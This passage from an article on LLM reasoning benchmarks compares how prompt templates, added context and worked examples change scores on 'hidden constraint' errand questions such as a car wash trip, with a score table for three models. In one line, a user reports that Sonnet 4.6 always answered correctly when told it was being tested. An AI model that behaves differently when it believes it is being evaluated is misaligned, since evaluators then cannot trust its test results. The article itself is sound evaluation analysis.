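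The instruction to list conditions looked much better on HOB, where models answered freely. These scores count a question as right only if all ten answers were right.

| Model | All 500 prompts | Constraint applies | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% → 74.8% | 71.8% → 82.4% | 58.9% → 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.2% → 57.8% | 66.9% → 57.0% | 28.4% → 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% → 74.8% | 84.5% → 84.5% | 60.3% → 61.7% |

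Llama 4 Scout's overall gain is misleading. The instruction was supposed to help with questions that have a hidden constraint, but it made the model worse at them. The overall score rose only because the model improved on the other questions.

GPT-5.4's scores, by contrast, rose by more than 10 points on both kinds of question, as they would with a real improvement, but its selectivity on CORE-100 fell by 0.044. Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement to a single cause, since the two sets differ in their questions, answer format and scoring. The HOB judge is unreliable on questions without the constraint, which casts doubt on that half of the gain. The requirement for ten right answers could also turn a small gain in consistency into a large gain in score. But the free format let GPT-5.4 list the conditions before it answered, so some of the improvement may be real.

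None of this refutes Jo's result. The template took Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 17 right answers out of 20, so it clearly changed how the model answered this question. Asking the same model about the gift card, with and without the template, would show whether the template made it better at working out what an errand requires or just more likely to recommend driving.

### Whether more context is the remedy

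Wunderlich proposes context engineering as the remedy, but the supporting experiment involved building a software agent, where a model may lack information about the tools it has to use. The car wash question is a poor match for that experiment because the models already know what a car wash is.

"Context" also covers several things, some of which work better than others. The most obvious kind is facts about the user's situation, and Jo's trials with Sarah's car in the driveway come closest to a direct test of it. They produced 30% right answers, up from zero but still far from a fix. Jo concludes that adding more facts is the wrong thing to try first, which is fair for this question and this model. But if a question depends on a fact the model can't know, such as a shop's opening hours, no template would make up for it.

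Some additions to the prompt work without giving any information about the errand. One user reported that Sonnet 4.6 always answered correctly when told it was being tested for intelligence. Such a warning might make a model look for a catch, but it might also make the model find a nonexistent one in an ordinary question, and the user doesn't mention testing that.

Wunderlich also suggests worked examples, which neither Jo nor Li and colleagues tested. A few solved errands, such as taking a bicycle to be repaired or a dog to the vet, might well teach a model to check what has to be brought along. The examples would also need to include errands where nothing has to be brought, or the model could learn to recommend bringing the car every time.

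The most dependable addition to a prompt is the hidden constraint. On CORE-100, stating it helped the models that had been missing it. A developer can do this only for requirements they anticipate, for instance by telling a garage's booking assistant that customers must bring their vehicles.
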